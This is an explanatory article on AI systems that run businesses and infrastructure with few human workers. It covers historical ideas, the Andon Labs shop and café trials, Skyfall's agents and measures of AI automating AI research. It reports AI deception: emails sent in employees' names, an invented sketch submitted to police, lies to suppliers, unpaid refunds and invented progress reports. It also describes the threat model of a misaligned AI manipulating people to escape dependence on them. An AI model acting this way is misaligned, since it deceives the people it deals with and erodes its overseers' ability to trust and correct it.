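# AI systems that run their own infrastructure and employ few or no people: effects on work, oversight and human leverage

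## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system in use today depends on people to write its software, run its data centres, supply its electricity and replace parts that fail. Writers on the future of AI have long imagined a system that runs businesses and its own infrastructure, hires people only for work it cannot do, and keeps running without its engineers once it can manage alone. No such system exists, and people who study the question disagree about whether one ever will.

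The sequence starts with someone in an office who asks an AI model to draft a contract or find a bug, reads the result and decides what to do with it. Next comes an AI agent, which is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one. An agent could manage a small business by ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. It would still need to hire people for physical work and legal signatures, quite possibly by the job. Haldar, in *The Automatic Corporation*, describes this as the intermediate step to a fully automated company. The firm breaks the human part of its work into micro-tasks and sends them to a crowd through services like Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs), so it employs nobody to do them. Later, the AI system operates its own data centre, secures its own power and sends robots to replace broken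 parts, after which the last engineers lose their jobs.

A company that makes AI could dismiss all its own engineers and still depend on many people elsewhere in the AI stack, meaning everything it takes to make and run AI: research, software, data centres, power, chip factories, their suppliers, mines and transport. For example, the AI stops if the power station does, and the power station needs electricians whom the AI company doesn't employ. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses the term self-sufficient AI for the far end of the sequence, where AI systems and their physical infrastructure could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Before that, she expects a period when robots work throughout the stack, people still do a few scattered tasks, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are. An operator who dismisses them may or may not be right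 that the system can cope without them.

### Who removes the people

In the simplest version, owners automate their firms to save money or time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition would push firms to do this whatever their managers felt about it, because a company that kept its AI under strict human oversight would lose ground to rivals that did not. Cotra expects that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI developers, chip factories and the firms that equip those factories will race to automate themselves. Both arguments are based on incentives, and neither shows how quickly real firms would respond to them.

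Owners can also give an AI system the authority to hire and fire, and it may then dismiss people without any owner deciding to. Something like this already happens to gig workers, on platforms where algorithms hire, evaluate, pay and fire them. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, one such platform, the American delivery company DoorDash, has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. An agent told more broadly to keep the service running and cut costs by a tenth might end an engineer's contract for the same reason it would cancel an unused software licence. Whoever gave the instruction may not have foreseen this, but they can take the authority back if they notice in time.

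The remaining possibility is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People can switch it off or cut its power, which would hinder nearly any goal it might have, so it deliberately works to stop depending on them. For a cost-cutting owner, that independence was only a by-product. Cotra notes that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too, and that they might do so partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. But she also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, so being needed gives people some protection but doesn't guarantee their safety.

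These cases could be hard to tell apart from the outside. A redundancy notice looks the same whether an owner wanted to save money or a misaligned system recommended the cut to make itself less dependent on people. An owner who cuts staff to save money would also bring about much of the independence that a misaligned system would seek.

### Jobs, oversight and leverage

Paid work is the obvious thing for people to lose, but they can lose it without losing other kinds of control, and vice versa.

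People can have jobs without having oversight of AI systems, which is the ability to see what a system does, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. For example, a supervisor might earn a good salary approving the changes that an AI system makes to a power grid. If the system makes thousands of changes an hour and she signs because the summaries look fine, she has no oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect her position to become common, since AI work would probably happen too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Oversight could also survive in a country where hardly anybody has paid work, if the public elects a government that can cut the power to any data centre and employs a handful of inspectors who understand what is going on inside.

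Leverage, by contrast, is the power to influence a decision by withholding something the decision-maker needs. Engineers might keep their jobs and understand their AI system well but have no leverage, because the service would carry on if they went on strike. Technicians at a chip factory might not know how an AI model works but could still hold up the supply of chips by walking out. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. In its milder form, people could stay well off throughout.

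### Where the idea comes from

The worry is much older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machinery, and three of its chapters quote the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. Although the book is a satire and not a forecast, the treatise discusses people's dependence on machines in some detail.

"The Book of the Machines", a treatise within Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, describes how steam engines depend on people. A stoker feeds the engine, and he relies on colliers, coal merchants, and the crews of coal trains and coal ships, whom Butler calls "an army of servants". Engines also need people to reproduce, but the treatise still credits them with a reproductive system, just as red clover has one although it needs the bumblebee to breed. Machines also hear through people: when one train whistles and another gets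 out of the way, it is a driver who hears the whistle. Butler then asks what happens when machines no longer need the driver's ears. Engines of his day already oiled themselves and regulated their own speed.

The driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but the treatise argues that in practice he stops it only where others have told him to, or when something blocks the line, because he depends on his employers for food and warmth. Much the same is true today of many people whose job includes a stop button. Butler adds that the population has grown because of steam power, so suddenly withdrawing it would bring chaos. Some Erewhonians are untroubled because they expect the machines to treat people kindly for as long as people are "in any way profitable to the machines", but the writer finds no comfort in that condition. One opponent's serious answer was that machines are extra limbs,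 as a spade lengthens the forearm. That argument works for a spade but less well for a machine that nobody is holding.

Butler's scenario has attendants but no companies. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced those in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected the first fully automated firms to grow out of existing ones, at first near cities and later on cheaper sites too hot, too poisonous or too remote for people. He wrote that workers can be replaced, but owners stay unless they sell. Everyone who owns nothing would then have no income, and at the extreme the robots would fill warehouses with goods that people cannot buy. His political solution was for voters to tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Robots would not get the vote. Companies would have corporate law written into their software,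 and law-abiding ones would have a built-in duty to suppress any that went rogue.

This is the most complete early list of what people might still hold once the jobs have gone: shares, votes, taxes and the law. Its weakness is that Moravec relied on voters but also expected the same companies to model human psychology so well that they would steer those voters, as customers, "like adults redirecting toddlers". By the time of his book *Robot* (1999), people's ownership had weakened too. A magazine summary, The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), describes corporations that people own "only nominally" and that repair, reproduce and redesign themselves. Moravec was cheerful about this and thought of the machines as humanity's children.

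Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is named after the term for an AI system, or a population of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In one chapter, Bostrom, a philosopher, considers a future in which many artificial minds compete for wages, and asks who would be around to enjoy the results. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, those minds might not be conscious if consciousness did not help them earn, and if they replaced people, the Earth would have an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom calls this a Disneyland with no children.

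He also thought that the people who remained might be very poor, scraping by on savings or state subsidies amid technology they could not afford. The reading-group notes call this unlikely and argue that people with some capital would do quite well as long as they did not multiply too fast and nobody took their property by theft or clever manoeuvring. Those are large assumptions, because in this scenario AI systems would be better than any human at such manoeuvring.

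In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines an economy that has lost its human owners and customers as well as its workers. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Next, an algorithmic investment fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms, so the economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

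Alexander imagines an economy that could sustain itself without human customers. One firm makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel, so the two could trade with each other and expand indefinitely. He then raises two objections. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on, so a closed loop should form only by accident, or if a very rich person paid for one without any obvious reason to. People also put up the first capital, which should make them the stockholders of last resort, though he doubts whether this is right. Even with these objections, the economy could still drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from a human buyer, and each layer is slightly out of line with the demands of the layer below, the hundredth may be far from anything a person asked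 for.

Alexander said he did not understand economics well enough to know whether a whole economy could become closed in this way, and he did not expect to see it happen. He thought superintelligence would more likely emerge suddenly from a laboratory, before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

### What has to be true

For the sequence to run to its end, AI must be able to do the cognitive work, which includes noticing that a supplier is about to fail and learning a job over several months, as well as answering hard questions. In January 2026 Cotra judged that AI agents still lagged people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. A system about as good as the staff, and cheaper, would be enough for the dismissals. It would not have to be superintelligent, conscious or hostile.

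Machines must also be able to do the physical work, and their success at thinking is little evidence that they can. When Moravec wrote in 1993, his university had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the best robot for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

The replacement also has to be cheaper, or at least faster. If a robot can change a cooling fan but costs more than the technician, the technician stays. Even cheap and capable AI has to be installed before it can run a power station, and Cotra allows that people might go on building and maintaining power stations after AI could have done the work. She doubts that this delay would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry. Price would matter less to a misaligned system, which might accept much higher costs to become independent of people.

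Lastly, the scenario assumes that neither the law nor the owners prevent it. Moravec trusted voters to keep robot companies under control, but Alexander thought that companies made of code and paid in cryptocurrency would be nearly impossible to regulate. He gave the example of an automated ride-hailing service whose cars would keep running even if the government arrested the programmer. Owners might hold back by continuing to pay engineers as a precaution. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who resist will be replaced by those who do not. Their argument is strongest where competition is fierce and weakest where every competitor must follow the same rule.

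These assumptions can fail one at a time, and where the sequence stops depends on which one fails. Without capable robots, AI managers would keep hiring people for physical work indefinitely. If the robots are capable but the law requires a responsible person, a company might employ only one person, to sign documents.

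## Can AI run a business today, and whom does it hire?

AI agents already run a handful of small businesses, all with help from people. The best documented is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real companies, leased the premises for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

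Luna has run on several of Anthropic's Claude models in turn. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), it designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) adds that Luna signed the shop up for rubbish collection and arranged for a security company to fit an alarm. Luna sees the shop through security cameras and deals with staff and suppliers by email, phone and chat.

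Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page gives the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", meaning that no person has to approve what the system does. The company calls safety that relies on such approval "a mirage", so it tests other controls in businesses it runs itself. Such a lab gets publicity both when its agents cope and when they fail in an entertaining way. Nearly all the figures on its shops come from the lab itself, directly or through reporters.

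### Whom the agents hired

Luna has no body, so it needed people to stock shelves and move furniture, as it explained in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week. It advertised two full-time jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews with its own camera off. When one applicant remarked on the camera, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" The interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes each, so Luna spent at most about five hours interviewing. It turned down students of physics and computer science because they had no retail experience.

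Haldar's online crowd of micro-task workers would be little use to this shop, because somebody has to be there all day. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Felix Johnson, the store lead, greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Luna wrote that he and his colleague were much better with customers than it had expected. Luna hired people by the job for one-off work such as the mural, whose painter said "I am just a worker trying to do a job", according to Claw Times.

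Luna's record as an employer is uneven. After a camera image showed an employee on the phone during a slow hour, it rewrote the staff handbook with stricter rules on phones, and Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, said this felt dystopian. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it had hired. No other outlet seems to have picked this up, and with so few employees it is hard to tell prejudice from a difference in experience. In daily practice, though, Luna was soft. It granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result, offered to lend an employee money and came close to breaking labour law, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*

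Andon Labs' second business with paid staff is a café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for baristas, screened their applications, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The baristas make and serve the coffee, which Mona can't do, and they soon had to deal with its ordering mistakes too. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

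So the people Mona hired for physical work also ended up checking their manager's work, which they could do because, unlike Mona, they were in the kitchen. An owner who counted only the coffee they made would underestimate how much the café relied on them.

### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced in the blog post *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire* that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. To the lab's knowledge, no AI boss had done this before. Gig platforms were already using algorithms to cut off drivers, so the claim holds only for agents like Luna that can write a handbook and discuss a case. The post calls Luna's decision "a single event", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

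Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. An agent of this kind can work with only a limited amount of text at a time and keeps the rest in stored notes, which don't affect what it does unless it looks them up.

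The employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. LobsterBlog, which draws on a report in TIME, counts 27 late arrivals by employees and says Luna answered every one with "no worries". Stan and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, however, both describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. That is hard to reconcile with 27 replies of "no worries", though an agent with a poor memory might have done both.

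Eventually a staff member at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own policies. Luna read the handbook and recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the staff member then told Luna that the employee had already had warnings. In IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna changed its recommendation only after it was asked to think more carefully about whether the employee suited the job. It then advised "parting ways". People at the lab reviewed the advice, agreed and carried out the dismissal.

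LobsterBlog concludes that the manager made the desired answer clear and Luna complied. That may be right, since AI models tend to go along with the person they are talking to. But Luna may instead have changed its advice because it had learned a relevant fact. Under the handbook, the correct next step was a warning for an employee with no formal warning on record, and dismissal for one who had already received warnings. The manager supplied the fact and the hint in the same conversation, so this case alone can't show which of them changed Luna's advice.

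Andon Labs also replayed the case on seven leading AI models. According to the lab's social media post, reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* (2026), Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, and most models would have done the same. The decision was therefore probably not a quirk of one model. The replay is weaker evidence that AI agents can manage staff. If it kept the manager's prompts, it tested whether a model will agree to a dismissal after somebody has assembled the case and asked about it, but Luna had difficulty in the weeks before anyone asked.

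Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and that the experiment had not shown AI to be more ruthless. Luna was told to make a profit and still put up with a worker who came late three times out of four, which gives the second point some support. The evidence would be stronger if it came from more than one shop, or from an agent told to cut the wage bill.

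Luna also remained lenient after a change of model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, and Luna replied "no stress, get here safe". The employee then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged the episode as "no issue".

### Do these businesses make money?

Andon Market does not, so far. Soon after the opening Luna predicted a profit within three months, a forecast that the founders called unlikely, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. Five months after receiving its $100,000, Luna had $61,186 left, according to LobsterBlog. (The Hustle has the shop "down $62k" after four months, and probably mistook the money remaining for the money lost.)

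How bad that is depends on whether Luna's account pays the rent. The balance fell by $38,814, and five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the account pays the rent, sales have roughly covered its other expenses. If Andon Labs pays the rent separately, the shop has lost nearly $39,000 before rent, which would be a very poor result for a small gift shop. The full three-year lease comes to $270,000. A landlord would have been unlikely to accept that commitment from a tenant with $100,000 and no history, so the lab's signature on the lease probably mattered more to the shop than the budget did.

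Luna spent some of the money on obvious mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, ended up with misprinted mugs, spent $700 on prints of its own art and kept reordering products that didn't sell.

The Stockholm café did worse for its size. It took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In May, *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press story in Daily Sabah, put total sales at more than $5,700 and the money left at under $5,000. The Hustle gives the original budget as over $21,000, so more than $16,000 of it was gone within weeks. Any new café has one-off costs, and a few weeks is too short to judge one. But Andon Labs has since published a post called *Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café*, listed in the writer Gwern Branwen's *‘tech economics’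 directory*, so the lab doesn't dispute the result.

Both shops grew out of Project Vend, which Andon Labs and Anthropic ran in Anthropic's office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed it under the name Claudius, with a web search tool to find products and an email tool to ask for physical help. Claudius lost money in this first phase, partly because it gave discounts to customers who asked and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that in a related trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

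Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had moved Claudius to newer models, given it better tools for tracking customers and stock, and added another agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. The chief executive agent was less useful. It was supposed to discipline Claudius but was nearly as lenient with customers.

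None of this shows how a person would have done with the same fridge or lease. A game is more useful than a shop for that comparison because many players can start from the same position. In late 2025, Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, built a game called Mini Amusement Parks in the style of the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that human players ran a park several times better than the leading AI agents did. This is the closest thing to a measured gap between human and AI managers, but it comes from a simulation, and some of the gap may have closed because the models are now a year old.

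Skyfall then moved on to real companies. In July 2026 it announced it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double that business's revenue within six months. By November it had bought three small digital businesses and put them under Steve-001, a network of AI agents. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business. At another it was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to judge.

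Skyfall reported these figures itself, and the 127.7% rise in revenue is hard to interpret without the starting amount. It could take a business from $1,000 a month to $2,277 or from $100,000 to $227,700. Revenue can also rise while profit falls, for example when a company spends more on advertising. There were only two businesses, with no similar ones under human managers for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the rise Steve-001 caused. However, these businesses had customers before any AI agent was involved, so they rely less on novelty than a shop that advertises that AI runs it.

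### Will better memory fix it?

Much of what went wrong looks temporary. Andon Labs names poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, and a firm might easily work around it. For example, payroll software could count late arrivals and send Luna the handbook after the third. Human managers rely on calendars and personnel files for the same reason. Project Vend's second phase supports this, because the shop improved when Anthropic added records and checks along with better models.

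Taking initiative may be harder for AI agents. Luna acted when someone gave it a task but otherwise did little, and other trials had the same problem. Evan Ratliff, an American journalist, founded a company called HurumoAI in 2025 for his podcast *Shell Game* and staffed it with AI agents. They did nothing unless something prompted them. When he asked about their progress, they described user tests that had never taken place. When he later joked about a company weekend away, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had bought to run them. He and a student who helped him got better results by limiting how often each agent could speak in a meeting. After about three months, the company had a working prototype of a web service that procrastinates on its user's behalf.

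Steve-001 had a similar problem. During a routine website update, a growth agent gave a task to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. The system eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. That supports the optimists, since the system made the repair itself, but the repair was a fairly ordinary one that human organisations also make when neither of two departments will take responsibility for a problem.

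Other failures involved deception and had little to do with memory or initiative. Mona sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that it also applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. Daily Sabah reports that in an earlier vending simulation, an agent promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. The lie to suppliers presumably increased profits. A longer memory would not fix these failures, and an agent that remembered more and planned further ahead might deceive people more effectively.

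Luna's leniency is another doubtful case. In July it recorded no issue when a promised half-hour delay became 91 minutes, even though it had both figures. Developers train assistants like Claude to be patient and agreeable, which suits a helper better than a boss. They could train a stricter model if customers wanted one, and the claim that AI managers are no more ruthless than people would then be less certain.

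### What people still did

People made some of the shops' decisions, although Petersson describes the shops as having no human "decision-makers", which Fortune (2026) distinguishes from having no humans. He and his co-founder Axel Backlund told NBC News that their team had built the technical system, opened Luna's bank and email accounts and given it a list of priorities, and that they still approved significant purchases. Luna's own post emphasises what it did without anyone's approval, such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards. Both accounts can be true if the lab reviews only large orders.

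| Trial | What the AI agents did | What people still did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Chose products, set prices, contacted wholesalers | Restocked the fridge on request | Lost money |
| HurumoAI | Wrote software, held meetings, reported progress (some of it invented) | Set the tasks, limited the meetings, checked the claims | A working prototype |
| Andon Market | Hired staff, drew up rotas, chose stock, set prices, placed most orders | Signed the lease, opened accounts, approved large purchases, served customers, moved goods, reminded Luna of its rules, carried out the dismissal | Sales but no profit; $61,186 left of $100,000 |
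| Stockholm café | Arranged electricity, internet and permits; planned the menu; found suppliers; hired baristas | Signed the lease, made and served coffee, caught impossible orders | More than $5,700 in sales; most of the budget gone by May |
| Steve-001 | Ran three online businesses, including website updates | Bought the businesses, set the direction, approved major decisions | Revenue up 127.7% at one, down 3% at another, third too new |

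In Stockholm, the agent Mona handled the café's permits, a job one might have expected to go to a person. It obtained permission for food handling and outdoor seating and set up the electricity and internet contracts, with little more instruction than to run the café profitably and ask for any tools it lacked. But the café also relied on human work it didn't pay for, since police officers had to deal with a made-up sketch. Simon Willison objected to the trial because suppliers and officials had never agreed to take part.

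Some of the support in San Francisco protected the staff. Andon Labs employs the shop workers itself and guarantees their pay so that, as the lab puts it, nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The law on who may employ people or own a company would have made a human employer hard to avoid anyway. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then intervene by chat. Luna wrote in April that it could "technically" fire employees, but when a dismissal was considered, Luna made a recommendation and people at the lab acted on it.

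### How much can a staged trial show?

A sceptic could say that Andon Market is more a research project than a business. The lab is responsible for the lease, the wages and the legal risk. Luna concedes in its post that curiosity brings in customers, and that curiosity may not last three years. An ordinary shopkeeper who lost money every month would have to borrow, renegotiate the rent or close. Those are among the hardest things a business owner does, and Luna hasn't faced any of them yet. Commenters on the forum Hacker News called the shop a stunt, and one asked for logs that would separate the human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied with a few examples from its week instead of logs.

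Andon Labs, which runs its San Francisco shop without human decision-makers, has several times as many staff as the shop. Y Combinator lists a team of eight, and Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP report, gives ten employees.

That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because most of the lab's people build software that could serve a thousand shops as easily as two, and someone only has to open a bank account once. If the lab opened a chain, which it has no plans to do according to The Hustle, the human effort per shop would fall steeply even if its agents never improved. Each shop would still need people to serve customers, lift boxes, notice problems such as a missing stove, and ask the agent whether it has forgotten something. Only the last task looks cheap to automate with present software.

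A research trial can also make an agent look worse than it would in commercial use. The lab wanted to see what Luna would do, so it had a reason to let mistakes continue. An ordinary owner would have set a spending limit after the toilet seat cover purchase and linked the rota to a time clock after the third late arrival. With those controls, the shop might have lost less money and run more smoothly, even with the same AI model. It would also have been less autonomous, because the owner would have done part of the managing by setting those rules.

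Skyfall's approach is closer to this ordinary kind of ownership, so its trial may be a better guide to what other companies will copy. The human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Steve-001 would have much more independence, and the owner a much smaller job, if it needed approval twice a month rather than twenty times a day. Skyfall has not said whether anyone worked at the businesses it bought. It had been looking for firms run by their owners or by a few staff and contractors, and the Canadian news site BetaKit reported that any workers would receive a "generous departure package".

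## When could an AI developer do without its engineers?

Skyfall could promise departure packages at the businesses it bought because a small online company can survive a few bad weeks. A company that develops AI would take a much bigger risk by dismissing its engineers, since they make the product that would replace them. Ajeya Cotra has a thought experiment for measuring that risk. Imagine that the whole technical staff vanishes tomorrow while the AI systems and computers stay as they are, and ask how much output the company would lose:

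loss = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

In every major part of the economy, losing all the people would always have meant losing 100% of output, as Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence. Modern farms have seed drills and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve as surely as they would have in the year 1000. The first change to look for is a loss slightly below 100%, which would mean that AI can produce something by itself, however slowly. Cotra calls this adequacy. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and at supremacy, removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person teamed with a chess program can match another program only by playing every move their own program chooses.

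Suppose people and AI at a laboratory together produce 100 units of progress a year, and the people would produce 30 without AI. Losing the AI would cut output by 70%. Which stage the laboratory has reached depends on how much the AI could produce without the people.

| Output of AI alone | Loss without people | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Below adequacy |
| 10 | 90% | Adequacy |
| 45 | 55% | Parity, because losing the AI would cost more (70%) |
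| 80 | 20% | Full automation of AI research, by Cotra's marker |
| 105 | −5%, a gain | Supremacy |

At parity in this example, the two losses add up to 125% because some of the output depends on both people and AI, and would be lost if either left.

Cotra's marker for full automation of AI research is that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary". A company that had just crossed it would still lose nearly a quarter of its progress by firing them, so engineers could still be useful after "full automation" in this sense.

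Cotra doubts that AI research has reached even adequacy. She expects that if teams of agents replaced every researcher and engineer, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, because agents can already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave them notes, and tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. No company is likely to test this directly, because one whose agents could barely manage alone would lose nearly all its progress by handing over the work. The evidence therefore has to come from measuring something else.

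### The share of code that AI writes

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are now integral to research at the leading AI companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that fully automated research is on the way. The most often cited figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

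Anthropic counts how many of the lines added to its production software it can trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Earlier, in March 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this hadn't happened even at Anthropic.

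Claude's share of the code can also rise without engineers writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Many engineers do type less code, and one Anthropic employee had written none for about five months, but the 80% figure alone doesn't show that.

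More importantly, the share of code that AI writes is a very poor guide to the loss in Cotra's test. On a team where AI writes 99% of the code, one engineer might still decide which experiments to run and notice when a result is nonsense. If the AI can't do any of her work, the team would lose all its output without her, just as it would have when she wrote every line. On another team, people might write half the code out of habit although AI could have written all of it, and their departure would reduce output much less.

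Anthropic's newer measure is more relevant to the question because it is based on who directs the work. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises while AI completes most of the task. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

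A person was still involved somewhere in all the work Anthropic measured. The work might have continued without them, though, since a supervisor may approve nine plans out of ten unchanged. To find out, Anthropic would have to withdraw the supervisors from some projects and compare the results with those of supervised projects.

### How much faster AI makes the work

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Cotra works there, but her colleagues did the study. They spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

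Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of one of the two losses in Cotra's test, the loss from removing AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 without AI. Losing AI would therefore reduce current progress by about 40%. The true loss may be larger, because researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. For parity, AI alone would have to deliver more than the 60% of current progress that people could deliver alone.

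METR's headline figures don't show whether AI alone could deliver 60% or nothing. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So even if AI has doubled the pace of development, all progress could stop if the people left.

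The doubling is uncertain too. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement because benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better.

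Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it studies but receives access and free use of their models.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The equivalent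 document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

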